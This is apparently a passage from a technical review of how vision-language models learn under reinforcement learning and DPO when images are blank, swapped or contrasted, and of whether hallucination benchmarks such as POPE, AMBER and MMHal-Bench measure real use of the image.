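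Larger models may benefit more because they find more right answers. With blank images, the untrained 7B model solved 9.7% of Geometry3K problems and the 3B model 7.6%. At those rates, at most about 40% of groups of five answers from the 7B model and 33% from the 3B model would contain a right answer, so most problems would give no useful signal about correctness at first. After training on blank images, the rates rose to 14.1% for the 7B model and 10.4% for the 3B model.

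This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang, Peng and colleagues give an example of the sound reasoning but don't measure how often rewarded answers contain it. They tested only Qwen2.5-VL, almost entirely on mathematics, and report no repeated runs or error bars.

Relying on one model family is risky here. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, describes text-only experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

 

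One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama under random rewards. Blank-image training differs because it keeps the correct rewards, but Qwen models may still improve under poor training conditions that would not help other models.

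### Replications, and tasks where training without images fails

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the Geometry3K experiment, with three runs per condition for the 3B model. On the dataset's own 601 test problems, normal training raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, training with no image by 13.7, and training with a plain grey image by 12.5. The no-image runs kept 0.57 of the normal gain and the grey-image runs kept 0.52, close to the earlier result. The three grey-image runs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. For the 7B model, a single grey-image run kept 0.78 of the gain (95% interval 0.64 to 0.92).

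Better formatting explains only part of this. The untrained 3B model gave no readable answer to 104 of the problems, but on the other 497, training without useful images kept just over half of the gain.

The gains almost vanished when Ye and colleagues removed the test images, regardless of how they had trained the model. Most of these problems are hard to solve without the information in the diagram, so better reasoning helps only when the model has the diagram. A gain learned without images can still depend on having them at test time.

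Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to physics and a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in *SeePhys Pro*. They trained the model on about 8,000 problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images, and then on the same problems with every image blacked out. They tested it on problems written in several forms.

| Form of the test problem | Untrained (%) | Normal training (%) | Black images (%) |
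|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in text | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Everything in the image | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

Training on black images worked at least as well as training on the real ones. The gap between the text and image forms grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training on real images and to 7.9 after training on black ones. On some other physics tests, including PhyX and OlympiadBench, training on real images was clearly better.

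Xiang and colleagues then deleted words from the text as well. Training on black images still improved MathVerse accuracy by up to 26.6 points with a quarter of the words removed, but the gain was nearly zero with all of them removed. The model was evidently learning from the remaining text rather than from some side effect of black images. These figures are peaks during training, which tend to overstate the gain in every condition.

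The result changes when the text gives no clue to the answer. Ye and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They made pairs of plots with the same question but different answers, so a model could not succeed by learning which answer usually goes with which question. After 30 steps of training with real images, accuracy on crowded new plots rose from 42.5% to about 75%. With grey images, accuracy did not improve in any of four runs, and the models had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

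Another of their experiments addresses the worry that text cues crowd out learning from images. They kept the real plots but added a written description to each training prompt, which often contained the answer. The models earned almost the same reward, but their later gain on plots without descriptions fell from 32.3 points to 12.0. The models therefore learned less from the images when they could often get the answer from the text. This is the best experimental support so far for the saturation argument about DPO, although the training method is different.

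### Text-only training that improves perception scores

Other researchers have trained VLMs on text written without any images in mind. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, found that this can raise scores even on questions about what a diagram shows. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two models that other teams had made from it by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. These were the first-stage versions of ReVisual-R1, from *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), and OVR. Each question had two choices, so guessing would score 50%.

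| What the question asks about | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | ReVisual-R1, text stage (%) | OVR, text stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 69.1 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| Parallel lines | 49.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 |
| Size of an angle | 68.1 | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| Points on one line | 59.5 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| Equal lengths | 57.4 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Length of a line | 86.6 | 81.7 | 83.2 |

Chung and colleagues think the models partly learned to recheck their initial judgments. They counted phrases such as "Wait" in the models' reasoning and found more where training had turned a wrong answer into a right one. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since harder questions may produce more of these phrases anyway. The models might also have become better at judging which choice was geometrically plausible.

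On full geometry problems, the two models gained 23 and 27 points when text described the diagram, but only about 6 points when they had to read the diagram themselves.

Chung and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with images improved perception scores, which seems to conflict with the idea that this training mainly strengthens reasoning. But they compared released models with different training data, and nobody retrained those models with blank images. Training on text alone can also raise perception scores, so the improvement doesn't show that the images were responsible.

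Training on text alone has also improved scores on image questions for models outside the Qwen family. *Magistral* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on text raised Mistral models' scores by 5 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and by 12 points on a harder version that puts the question inside the image. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that training Gemma3-12B on text improved its performance on image questions that need reasoning, but hardly at all on simple factual ones.

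In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO on text-only medical questions to raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six medical image tests from 53.5% to 54.9%. The average was lower after GRPO on questions with images. However, the two sets contained different questions, and those with images were probably of lower quality, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the images themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on the text-only set lowered the average to 43.8%.

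Transfer from text can also fail when the task is to read an image. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-8B on 20,000 questions about the contents of a board. The model located objects in images 100% of the time after training on images of the boards, but only 20.8% of the time after training on the same boards written out as text. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) found that skills learned almost perfectly from text did not automatically work on images, though they gave later training with images a better start.

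### What carries over to DPO

These experiments make the no-image DPO result more believable. They show that a VLM can improve on image questions without learning from images. Their gains are larger than in the DPO result, and some of the runs were repeated. They also show that training on blank images need not harm a model's ability to use real ones.

The retained gains themselves don't carry over, because GRPO and DPO learn from different signals. GRPO reinforces answers that the model wrote itself and that a program found correct. When neither the text nor the image allows a right answer, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce and stops learning. DPO learns from fixed pairs, so it always has a winner to favour. The text alone is usually enough to identify that winner, as the text-only reward models showed, so DPO could keep learning where GRPO would stall.

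Another difference is that the GRPO gains seem to come largely from better reasoning about mathematics and physics, while text-only gains from DPO would more likely come from caution or style. A result on geometry problems is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained without photographs will hallucinate fewer objects.

Compared with GRPO, DPO could do worst when images are swapped. Under GRPO, a wrong diagram usually leads to wrong answers, which earn no reward, so most mismatched problems have little effect. DPO doesn't filter out these problems in this way, so random images might damage a model under DPO even if they don't under GRPO.

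## Objectives that can be lowered only by using the image

If ordinary DPO leaves visual information in its training data unused, a loss that text alone cannot lower should produce larger gains from the same data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a comparison between two images to the usual comparison between two answers. Combined with another added term, the image comparison raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score to 2.96, compared with 2.28 after ordinary DPO. Other teams have found similar advantages on other models, though not on every test. But an added comparison can also help for reasons that have little to do with vision, and ordinary DPO does much better when its training pairs differ in visual details.

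### Holding the answer fixed and changing the image

An image comparison keeps the question and the chosen answer, and sets the original image $m$ against a worse one, $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m',q,y_w)\big)\big].$$

The part of the implicit reward that depends only on the text is the same for both images, so it cancels. For example, the answer "The kitchen is empty" might be paired with a photograph of an empty kitchen and one of a kitchen with a man in it. If training raises the answer's log-probability by 3 with both photographs, the margin is 0 and the loss stays at 0.693. If training raises it by 3 with the first photograph and lowers it by 7 with the second, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1 and the loss falls to 0.313.

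This loss cannot train a model without images, because the two inputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero. *VEPO* (2026), which blacks out the parts of an image that matter most to the question, gives the same reason for comparing images, which is that a model can satisfy ordinary DPO from language patterns alone.

But the loss falls whenever the model treats the two images differently, for any reason. If $m'$ is blurred or has a black patch, the model only needs to detect the damage. The margin can also grow solely because the answer becomes less likely with the damaged image, which doesn't necessarily change what the model writes about an intact one.

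The image comparison also doesn't follow from the reward problem that DPO solves. The normalizing term $Z$ cancels in DPO only because both answers share an image. With two images, the exact loss would contain an extra term, $\beta \log \big(Z(m,q)/Z(m',q)\big)$, which these methods drop. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) both make this point. The comparison may still be a useful training signal.

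### What the image term adds in mDPO

Wang and colleagues' full loss, mDPO, is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, an image term that uses a random crop as the worse image, and an anchor term, $-\log \sigma(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \delta)$. With $\delta = 0$, the anchor pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above zero, which counters DPO's tendency to make good answers less likely. They trained Bunny with each added term removed in turn.

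| Loss | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate | CHAIR$_s$ (%) | CHAIR$_i$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Without the anchor term | 2.50 | 0.48 | 34.3 | 5.7 |
| Without the image term | 2.36 | 0.53 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| Without either (ordinary DPO) | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3 | 7.6 |

The CHAIR figures come from Object HalBench. Adding only the image term to ordinary DPO raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.22, about one standard error if the grades have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. Adding only the anchor raised it by 0.08, and adding both raised it by 0.68. That is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so much of the benefit seems to depend on combining them.

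The Object HalBench evidence is stronger. The image term alone removed hallucinated objects from about 30 of 300 descriptions, a reduction of roughly 2.5 standard errors even if the two models' answers are treated as independent.

Some of the drop in hallucination could come from caution, with the model mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, Bunny's hallucination rate was 58.9% with ordinary DPO and 37.7% with mDPO, but coverage also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 34.5% to 24.5%, while coverage was 52.4%, slightly above the untrained model's 51.8%. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for the LLaVA result, though the model may have learned which objects are risky to mention.

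The most striking gain was on MMHal-Bench's 12 false-premise questions. Bunny's average grade on them was 4.17 after mDPO, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 0.83 before training. These questions account for 32 of the 65 grade points by which mDPO beat ordinary DPO on the whole test. On the other 84 questions, mDPO's average lead was about 0.4 points.

A rise from 1.50 to 4.17 is too large to plausibly be noise, even with 12 questions. But all 12 questions have false premises, so a model could also get this gain by learning to contradict questions. That should lower its scores on questions with true premises, but mDPO lost only two points each on the attribute and environment questions. Better use of the image is therefore the likelier explanation, though a test that mixed true and false premises about the same objects would be more convincing.

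### Random images as rejected inputs

Wang and colleagues also tried other kinds of worse image, including random ones. The model still received the right image whenever it compared two answers, so the random-image run is not a swapped-image test.

| Worse image in mDPO | MMHal-Bench score | CHAIR$_s$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| Standard image augmentation | 2.82 | 32.3 |
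| Random image | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| No image term | 2.36 | 40.3 |

With random images, the image term added 0.45 to the MMHal-Bench score but did not improve CHAIR$_s$. Telling a kitchen from a bus is easy, and learning to do so apparently doesn't stop a model from mentioning objects that aren't in the kitchen. It is less clear why the MMHal-Bench score rose so much, though part of the gain may come from something other than closer attention to detail.

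*PEA-DPO* reports that creating the worse image by removing the content relevant to the question worked better than random masking, rotation, cropping or blacking out the whole image. This also suggests that the model learns more when the worse image is harder to reject.

### Repeats on other models

Three other teams each compared ordinary DPO with mDPO on the same data. Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) used 10,000 Silkie pairs in *LPOI*, while the other two teams used about 21,400 examples from a newer dataset.

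| Study | Model | Test | Base | Ordinary DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ (%) | 49.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Idefics2-8B | MMHal-Bench score | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.80 |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench score | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
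| Liu, Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ (%) | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy (%) | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 59.1 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| Deng and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 62.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |

mDPO did better in most of these comparisons. Its extra computation doesn't seem to be the reason. When Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave each method 20 hours on one graphics card, Idefics2-8B scored 2.29 on MMHal-Bench after ordinary DPO and 2.71 after mDPO.

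The exception is Liu, Song and colleagues' Object HalBench result, where ordinary DPO beat mDPO by seven points. They attribute this to noise about fine visual details in their training answers. Alternatively, ordinary DPO may have made the model more cautious, which would improve its CHAIR score.

Results on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations seem to support this. Ordinary DPO left accuracy flat but raised the F1 score from 74.5 to 82.6, which suggests the model changed its balance of yes and no answers without getting more of them right. With mDPO, accuracy rose by nearly nine points.

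An ablation of SymMPO, Liu, Song and colleagues' own method, is evidence against crediting that rise to the image term. SymMPO ranks two answers on each of two similar images, with a different winner for each image. It also has an anchor and a very lightly weighted consistency term. Removing the two-image ranking lowered its score on the yes-or-no questions from 82.6% to 81.7%, while removing the anchor lowered it to 79.5%.

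Most of the accuracy gain over ordinary DPO therefore didn't depend on the two-image ranking. The anchor also trains the model on the second image and its correct answer, so the gain could come from regularization, extra data or both. The ranking seems to matter more on MMHal-Bench, where removing it lowered the score from 2.89 to 2.53.

### Image comparisons on their own

Luo and colleagues' Image-DPO trains the model to favour an answer paired with a clean image over the same answer paired with an edited, blurred or pixelated one. On ViLP with distractor facts, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 205 of 600 unexpected answers right after Image-DPO, compared with 188 after Text-DPO and 178 before training. Without the facts, the counts were 236, 227 and 226.

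Image-DPO's lead of 17 items over Text-DPO is only about one standard error if the two scores are independent. Training on corrupted images alone probably doesn't explain the lead, because Text-DPO did no better with corrupted images than with clean ones. Image-DPO also raised LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 32.3 and lowered its CHAIR$_s$ from 49.1% to 45.0%. Cambrian-8B's ViLP score more than doubled, but that model had often broken the one-word rule, so better formatting may explain much of the rise.

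The Image-DPO loss, as printed, compares probability ratios without taking logarithms, so the effect of the text doesn't cancel completely. Once the model favours the answer slightly more with the clean image, making the answer more likely with each image widens the difference and lowers the loss.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues found no such benefit from image comparisons alone. Their method, LPOI, gradually masks the main object in an image and trains the model to assign the chosen answer a lower probability as more of the object is masked. LPOI normally combines this ranking loss with ordinary DPO and an anchor term. They trained Idefics2-8B on 5,000 pairs with different parts of the combined loss.

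| Loss | MMHal-Bench score | CHAIR$_s$ (%) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.62 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Image ranking only | 2.50 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Image ranking and anchor | 2.56 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Full LPOI | 2.74 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The image ranking made almost no difference by itself, and the gain appeared only when the model also compared answers. If ordinary DPO failed only because it ignored images, the ranking alone should have helped. Perhaps the ranking taught the model to react to masked objects without changing what it wrote about intact pictures. But the differences are small, since Idefics2-8B already hallucinated little. The gap in CHAIR$_s$ between the base model and full LPOI is about two descriptions in 300.

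Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly. Replacing answer comparisons with image comparisons lowered the average benchmark score by 1.97 points when the second image came from an image generator, but by only 0.56 points when it was a careful edit of the original. They attribute the lower scores to the dropped $Z$ term. A visual shortcut could also explain them, because generated images differ from photographs in overall style. Under either explanation, the decrease should be smaller with the edited images, which are much closer to the originals.

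### Real image pairs in pathology

Zhang and colleagues use their pairs of real slides with opposite findings, matched by cancer type and hospital, instead of artificial images. Their method, Pair-DPO, trains the model to favour each answer more on the slide where it is true than on the slide where it is false. Each slide is right for one answer and wrong for the other, so the model can't succeed by always rejecting the same slide.

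They use three measures of whether a model relies on the slide. *Evidence-weighted accuracy* combines accuracy with the gain from seeing the image:

$$\text{EWA} = A_{\text{image}} \times \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blind}}}{1 - A_{\text{blind}}}\right).$$

The main model scored 67.35% with the slides and 57.76% with blank images, on questions that general-purpose VLMs tended to get wrong from the text. The slides raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, which is 22.7% of the gap between the blank-image score and 100%. Multiplying that 22.7% by 0.6735, the accuracy with slides, gives an EWA of 15.29%.

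*Sensitivity* is the average total change in the answer probabilities when one slide of a pair replaces the other, on a scale from 0 to 2. A model can score well on it by reacting to irrelevant differences such as staining, so *directional accuracy* measures how often the right answer goes with the right slide among pairs where the model changes its answer, with chance at 50%.

All the trained runs below took 2,000 steps from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Cross-entropy is ordinary supervised training on the correct answers. The mDPO runs use only mDPO's image term, and the worse image is a slide with the relevant regions removed. Brackets give 95% intervals.

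| Training | EWA (%) | Directional accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 12.70 [9.91–15.49] | 59.1 | 0.072 [0.067–0.080] |
| Cross-entropy | 12.55 [9.70–14.80] | 60.5 | 0.084 [0.080–0.088] |
| Cross-entropy and mDPO pairs | 13.94 [10.98–16.91] | 60.7 | 0.090 [0.085–0.096] |
| Cross-entropy and Pair-DPO | 15.29 [12.38–18.21] | 65.5 | 0.108 [0.102–0.114] |
| mDPO pairs only | 13.88 [11.13–16.63] | 57.7 | 0.067 [0.062–0.073] |
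| Pair-DPO only | 16.69 [13.96–19.43] | 64.8 | 0.190 [0.180–0.202] |

The EWA intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Pair-DPO clearly increases sensitivity, but the gain of 0.108 is small on a scale that runs to 2.

More training on mDPO pairs didn't make the model more sensitive to the finding. Sensitivity was 0.090 when the researchers mixed these pairs with supervised training, but 0.067 when they used the pairs alone, slightly below the starting checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to spot the missing regions instead of reading the tissue. That is plausible, but the pairs-only run also left out supervised training, which slightly raises sensitivity by itself. Either way, a loss that requires the model to respond to images can still fail to make it more sensitive to the finding.

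None of these runs used ordinary response-pair DPO. They show that a model can learn something from real image pairs that it didn't learn from further supervised training, but they don't show that it would have failed to learn the same thing from ordinary DPO.

### The same method on ordinary photographs

Zhang and colleagues then applied Pair-DPO to eight general VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used NaturalBench, in which each question is paired with two photographs and has a different answer for each. The main score counts a group of two questions and two images as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly for both images.

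| Model | Untrained (%) | Cross-entropy (%) | Pair-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 | 18.4 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

Across all eight models, supervised training on these pairs raised the score by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Most of the gain therefore came from supervised training. This makes sense because, even without a preference loss, a model can't fit such pairs from the text alone.

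Pair-DPO also raised sensitivity by 6% to 25% over supervised training, with intervals that didn't overlap for six of the eight models. Ranking two answers on each image, as SymMPO does, raised sensitivity for six models too, but by less than Pair-DPO did. Comparing answers can therefore make a model more responsive to images if the right answer changes with the image.

The type of image pair also mattered. When the second photograph was merely similar to the first and might have the same answer, seven of the eight models had a lower main score than with supervised training.

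### Ordinary DPO with better image pairs

To test the role of the data, Wu and colleagues trained two models with ordinary DPO and mDPO, on either about 10,000 VLFeedback pairs or their own pairs of contrasting images. They also trained with their own loss, S-VCO, on the contrasting images. S-VCO trains the model to assign an answer a higher probability with the matching image, and a lower probability with the contradictory image, than it does with no image. It does this for both images in each pair. The table gives the average relative improvement over the base model across eight benchmarks.

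| Training data | Loss | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | Ordinary DPO | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| VLFeedback | mDPO | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| Contrasting images | Ordinary DPO | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| Contrasting images | mDPO | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| Contrasting images | S-VCO | +12.2% | +8.6% |

mDPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO when both were trained on VLFeedback, but ordinary DPO did as well or much better when they were trained on the contrasting images. Changing DPO's training data helped far more than adding mDPO's extra terms. The contrasting answers differ in specific visual details, so using the image does more to lower DPO's loss. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the contrasts may not explain the whole improvement.

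S-VCO's further lead suggests that ordinary DPO didn't learn everything it could from this data. But S-VCO also trains on both images as correct examples. When Wu and colleagues treated only one of the images as correct, S-VCO's improvement on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B fell from 8.6% to 6.0%, only slightly above ordinary DPO's 4.7%. Supervised training on both images made the model 2.0% worse than its base version, so more examples alone don't explain S-VCO's advantage.

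The Bunny experiment without images also used VLFeedback pairs, on which ordinary DPO gained almost nothing here. The Bunny result may therefore depend as much on those pairs as on the DPO loss.

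## Whether benchmark scores reflect use of the image

Getting the same score after training with and without images is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Models do very badly on most of the common hallucination tests when given a black picture instead of the image, so doing well on them requires the image. But a rough view of the scene is often enough to do fairly well, and a model can improve some scores by mentioning fewer things.

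### Damaging the test images

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on damaged images without changing the questions. They blacked out half or three quarters of each image, mixed it with random noise (which they call blur), or replaced it with an all-black picture as the no-image condition. Their main test was a 300-question sample of POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. They also used A-OKVQA, which requires general knowledge as well as the image, and MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the models.

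| Test | Model | Intact | Half black | Three quarters black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 50 |
| POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 86 | 78 | 71 | 50 |
| A-OKVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 38 |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 89 | 77 | 69 | 70 | 47 |
| MME | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80 | 73 | 69 | 72 | 50 |
| MME | Qwen3-VL-8B | 88 | 81 | 76 | 79 | 52 |

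Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls much less than the loss of three quarters of the image would suggest. That conclusion depends partly on the baseline. Guessing gives 50% on POPE, so LLaVA's fall from 94% to 76% removes about 40% of its advantage over guessing. The remaining quarter of the image may also still contain the object, or at least show what kind of place it is.

Their tests on single objects are more telling. In 117 pictures, they used an image editor to replace the object in the question with something else. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered that the original object was there 63% of the time. The best of the six models tested, Qwen3-VL-4B, did so 27% of the time. The models apparently inferred the object from the rest of the scene, such as a glove from a baseball game.

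Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model favours its answer. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", Lan and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". The average difference was 4.56 with the intact image, 2.20 with the object's pixels blacked out, 1.05 with the object replaced and −0.14 with no image. The difference for a question could therefore halve without changing the model's answer. Training could also widen the difference without changing the POPE score, particularly for a model that already gets 94% right.

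### AMBER with noisy, blacked-out and missing images

AMBER's description task offers no yes-or-no answer to guess. These are two models' results on it, in percent.

| Model | Test image | CHAIR | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Intact | 6.8 | 47.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% noise | 6.8 | 45.3 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75% noise | 7.6 | 42.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Half black | 11.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 |
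| Qwen3-VL-8B | No image | 76.6 | 13.4 | 95.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Intact | 7.4 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75% noise | 10.2 | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No image | 48.3 | 6.4 | 64.3 |

AMBER scores depend on the image. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given no image, more than three quarters of the objects it mentioned were wrong, and nearly every description contained an error.

Yet adding noise to the images lowered the same model's hallucination rate. With 75% noise, about 61 fewer of the 1,004 descriptions mentioned an absent object, a drop of roughly three standard errors. CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, rose slightly, so the descriptions were not more accurate. They covered less of what was in the pictures, which can lower the rate by itself. But blacking out half the picture made Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinate more, and noise barely changed LLaVA's rate.

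InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B named nothing when they had no image, so they scored zero for both hallucination and coverage. Qwen3-VL-32B's hallucination rate fell from 26.9% with intact images to 5.1% without them, while its coverage fell from 37.6% to 0.4%. Judged by hallucination rate alone, all three models would appear to do best without an image.

### Fewer errors and fewer objects after DPO

Standard DPO also tends to lower both hallucination and coverage, though the loss of coverage can be small. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard DPO for one pass over 8,386 preference pairs.

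| Measure (%) | Base | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench CHAIR$_s$ | 53.00 | 37.67 |
| Object HalBench CHAIR$_i$ | 15.72 | 11.98 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.70 | 5.20 |
| AMBER hallucination rate | 35.90 | 25.20 |
| AMBER coverage | 51.70 | 49.90 |
| POPE precision | 89.92 | 90.63 |
| POPE recall | 79.13 | 78.07 |
| POPE F1 | 84.18 | 83.88 |

Unlike noise, DPO lowered AMBER's CHAIR score as well as the hallucination rate, so a larger share of the objects the model named were in the image. But Alqahtani and colleagues warn that total scores can't separate errors the model removed from correct content it left out. To do that, researchers would have to compare the two models' descriptions of each image. The study used one base model and reports no repeated runs.

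Some of Lee's results on the same base model suggest that a change of prompt can produce such a gain without further training. Asking the model to describe each AMBER image briefly lowered its CHAIR score from 7.5% to 6.1%, while coverage fell from 51.8% to 50.6%. The reduction in CHAIR is more than half of what Alqahtani and colleagues obtained with DPO, with a slightly smaller loss of coverage. The comparison is rough because the results come from two studies, but the base model scored nearly the same in both.

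On COCO photographs, the brief prompt shortened the average description from 90 to 74 words and lowered CHAIR$_i$ from 14.4% to 11.5%. But longer descriptions can also lower CHAIR$_i$, because it counts every mention, including repeated mentions of things the model has already identified correctly. In Lee's captions, between 57% and 65% of mentions repeated a kind of object that the caption had already named.

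Lee made HA-DPO, a preference-trained version of LLaVA, write longer captions until it covered as many real objects as the base model. HA-DPO's CHAIR$_i$ was then 1.7 points better than the base model's. When Lee counted each kind of object only once per caption, HA-DPO's error rate was 1.2 points worse, although that difference could easily be noise. Repeated mentions had risen from 60% to 83% of all object mentions. A fair comparison of hallucination should therefore match the share of real objects named and count each kind of object once per caption, since matching the number of words does neither.

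Lee also found that, on a second set of 500 photographs, the untrained model had named 46% to 48% of the object categories that were present in the images but missed by the trained models RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. Much of what the trained models dropped was therefore correct.

Lee then added objects from the untrained model's captions back to the trained models' captions, starting with those the untrained model was most confident about, until coverage was within a point of the original level. The next table gives the share of distinct objects that were wrong, which was 26.9% for the untrained model.

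| Model | Original captions (%) | After adding objects back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 | 25.0 |
| CSR | 12.2 | 25.8 |

Most of the advantage disappeared, though this method probably understates the models' gains. More than half of the objects Lee added were wrong, and a better way of choosing them would have preserved more of the improvement. RLAIF-V still kept a five-point lead.

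The same trade-off appears in methods that reduce hallucination without retraining the model. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six of them. Lower hallucination rates often came with fewer mentions of real objects or less detail, and the improvements did not reliably carry over to broader tests of perception and reasoning.

On POPE, a more cautious model answers yes less often. Lee added a constant to the untrained model's preference for yes over no, so that it gave as many yes answers as each trained model. Its accuracy then came within 0.8 points of each trained model's. For RLAIF-V, accuracy had fallen by 3.4 to 5.6 points after training. Answering POPE's questions may require the image, but preference training changed these models' scores mostly by changing how readily they said yes.

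### High scores without any image

Some benchmarks fail in a more basic way, because models can answer many of the questions from the text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of images and video, with the images removed and without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical tests near the top.

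These shares include lucky guesses. For three of the benchmarks, the last column gives a stricter measure, the share of each model's advantage over guessing that remained without the images. It is calculated from the counts of correct answers without images.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Model | With images (%) | Blind score (%) | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 45% |
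| MMMU-Pro | 25 | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 31% |
| MicroVQA | 20 | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 57% |
| MicroVQA | 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 25% |

Images therefore contributed more than the headline figures suggest, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. But a model could improve substantially on these tests by using the text better.

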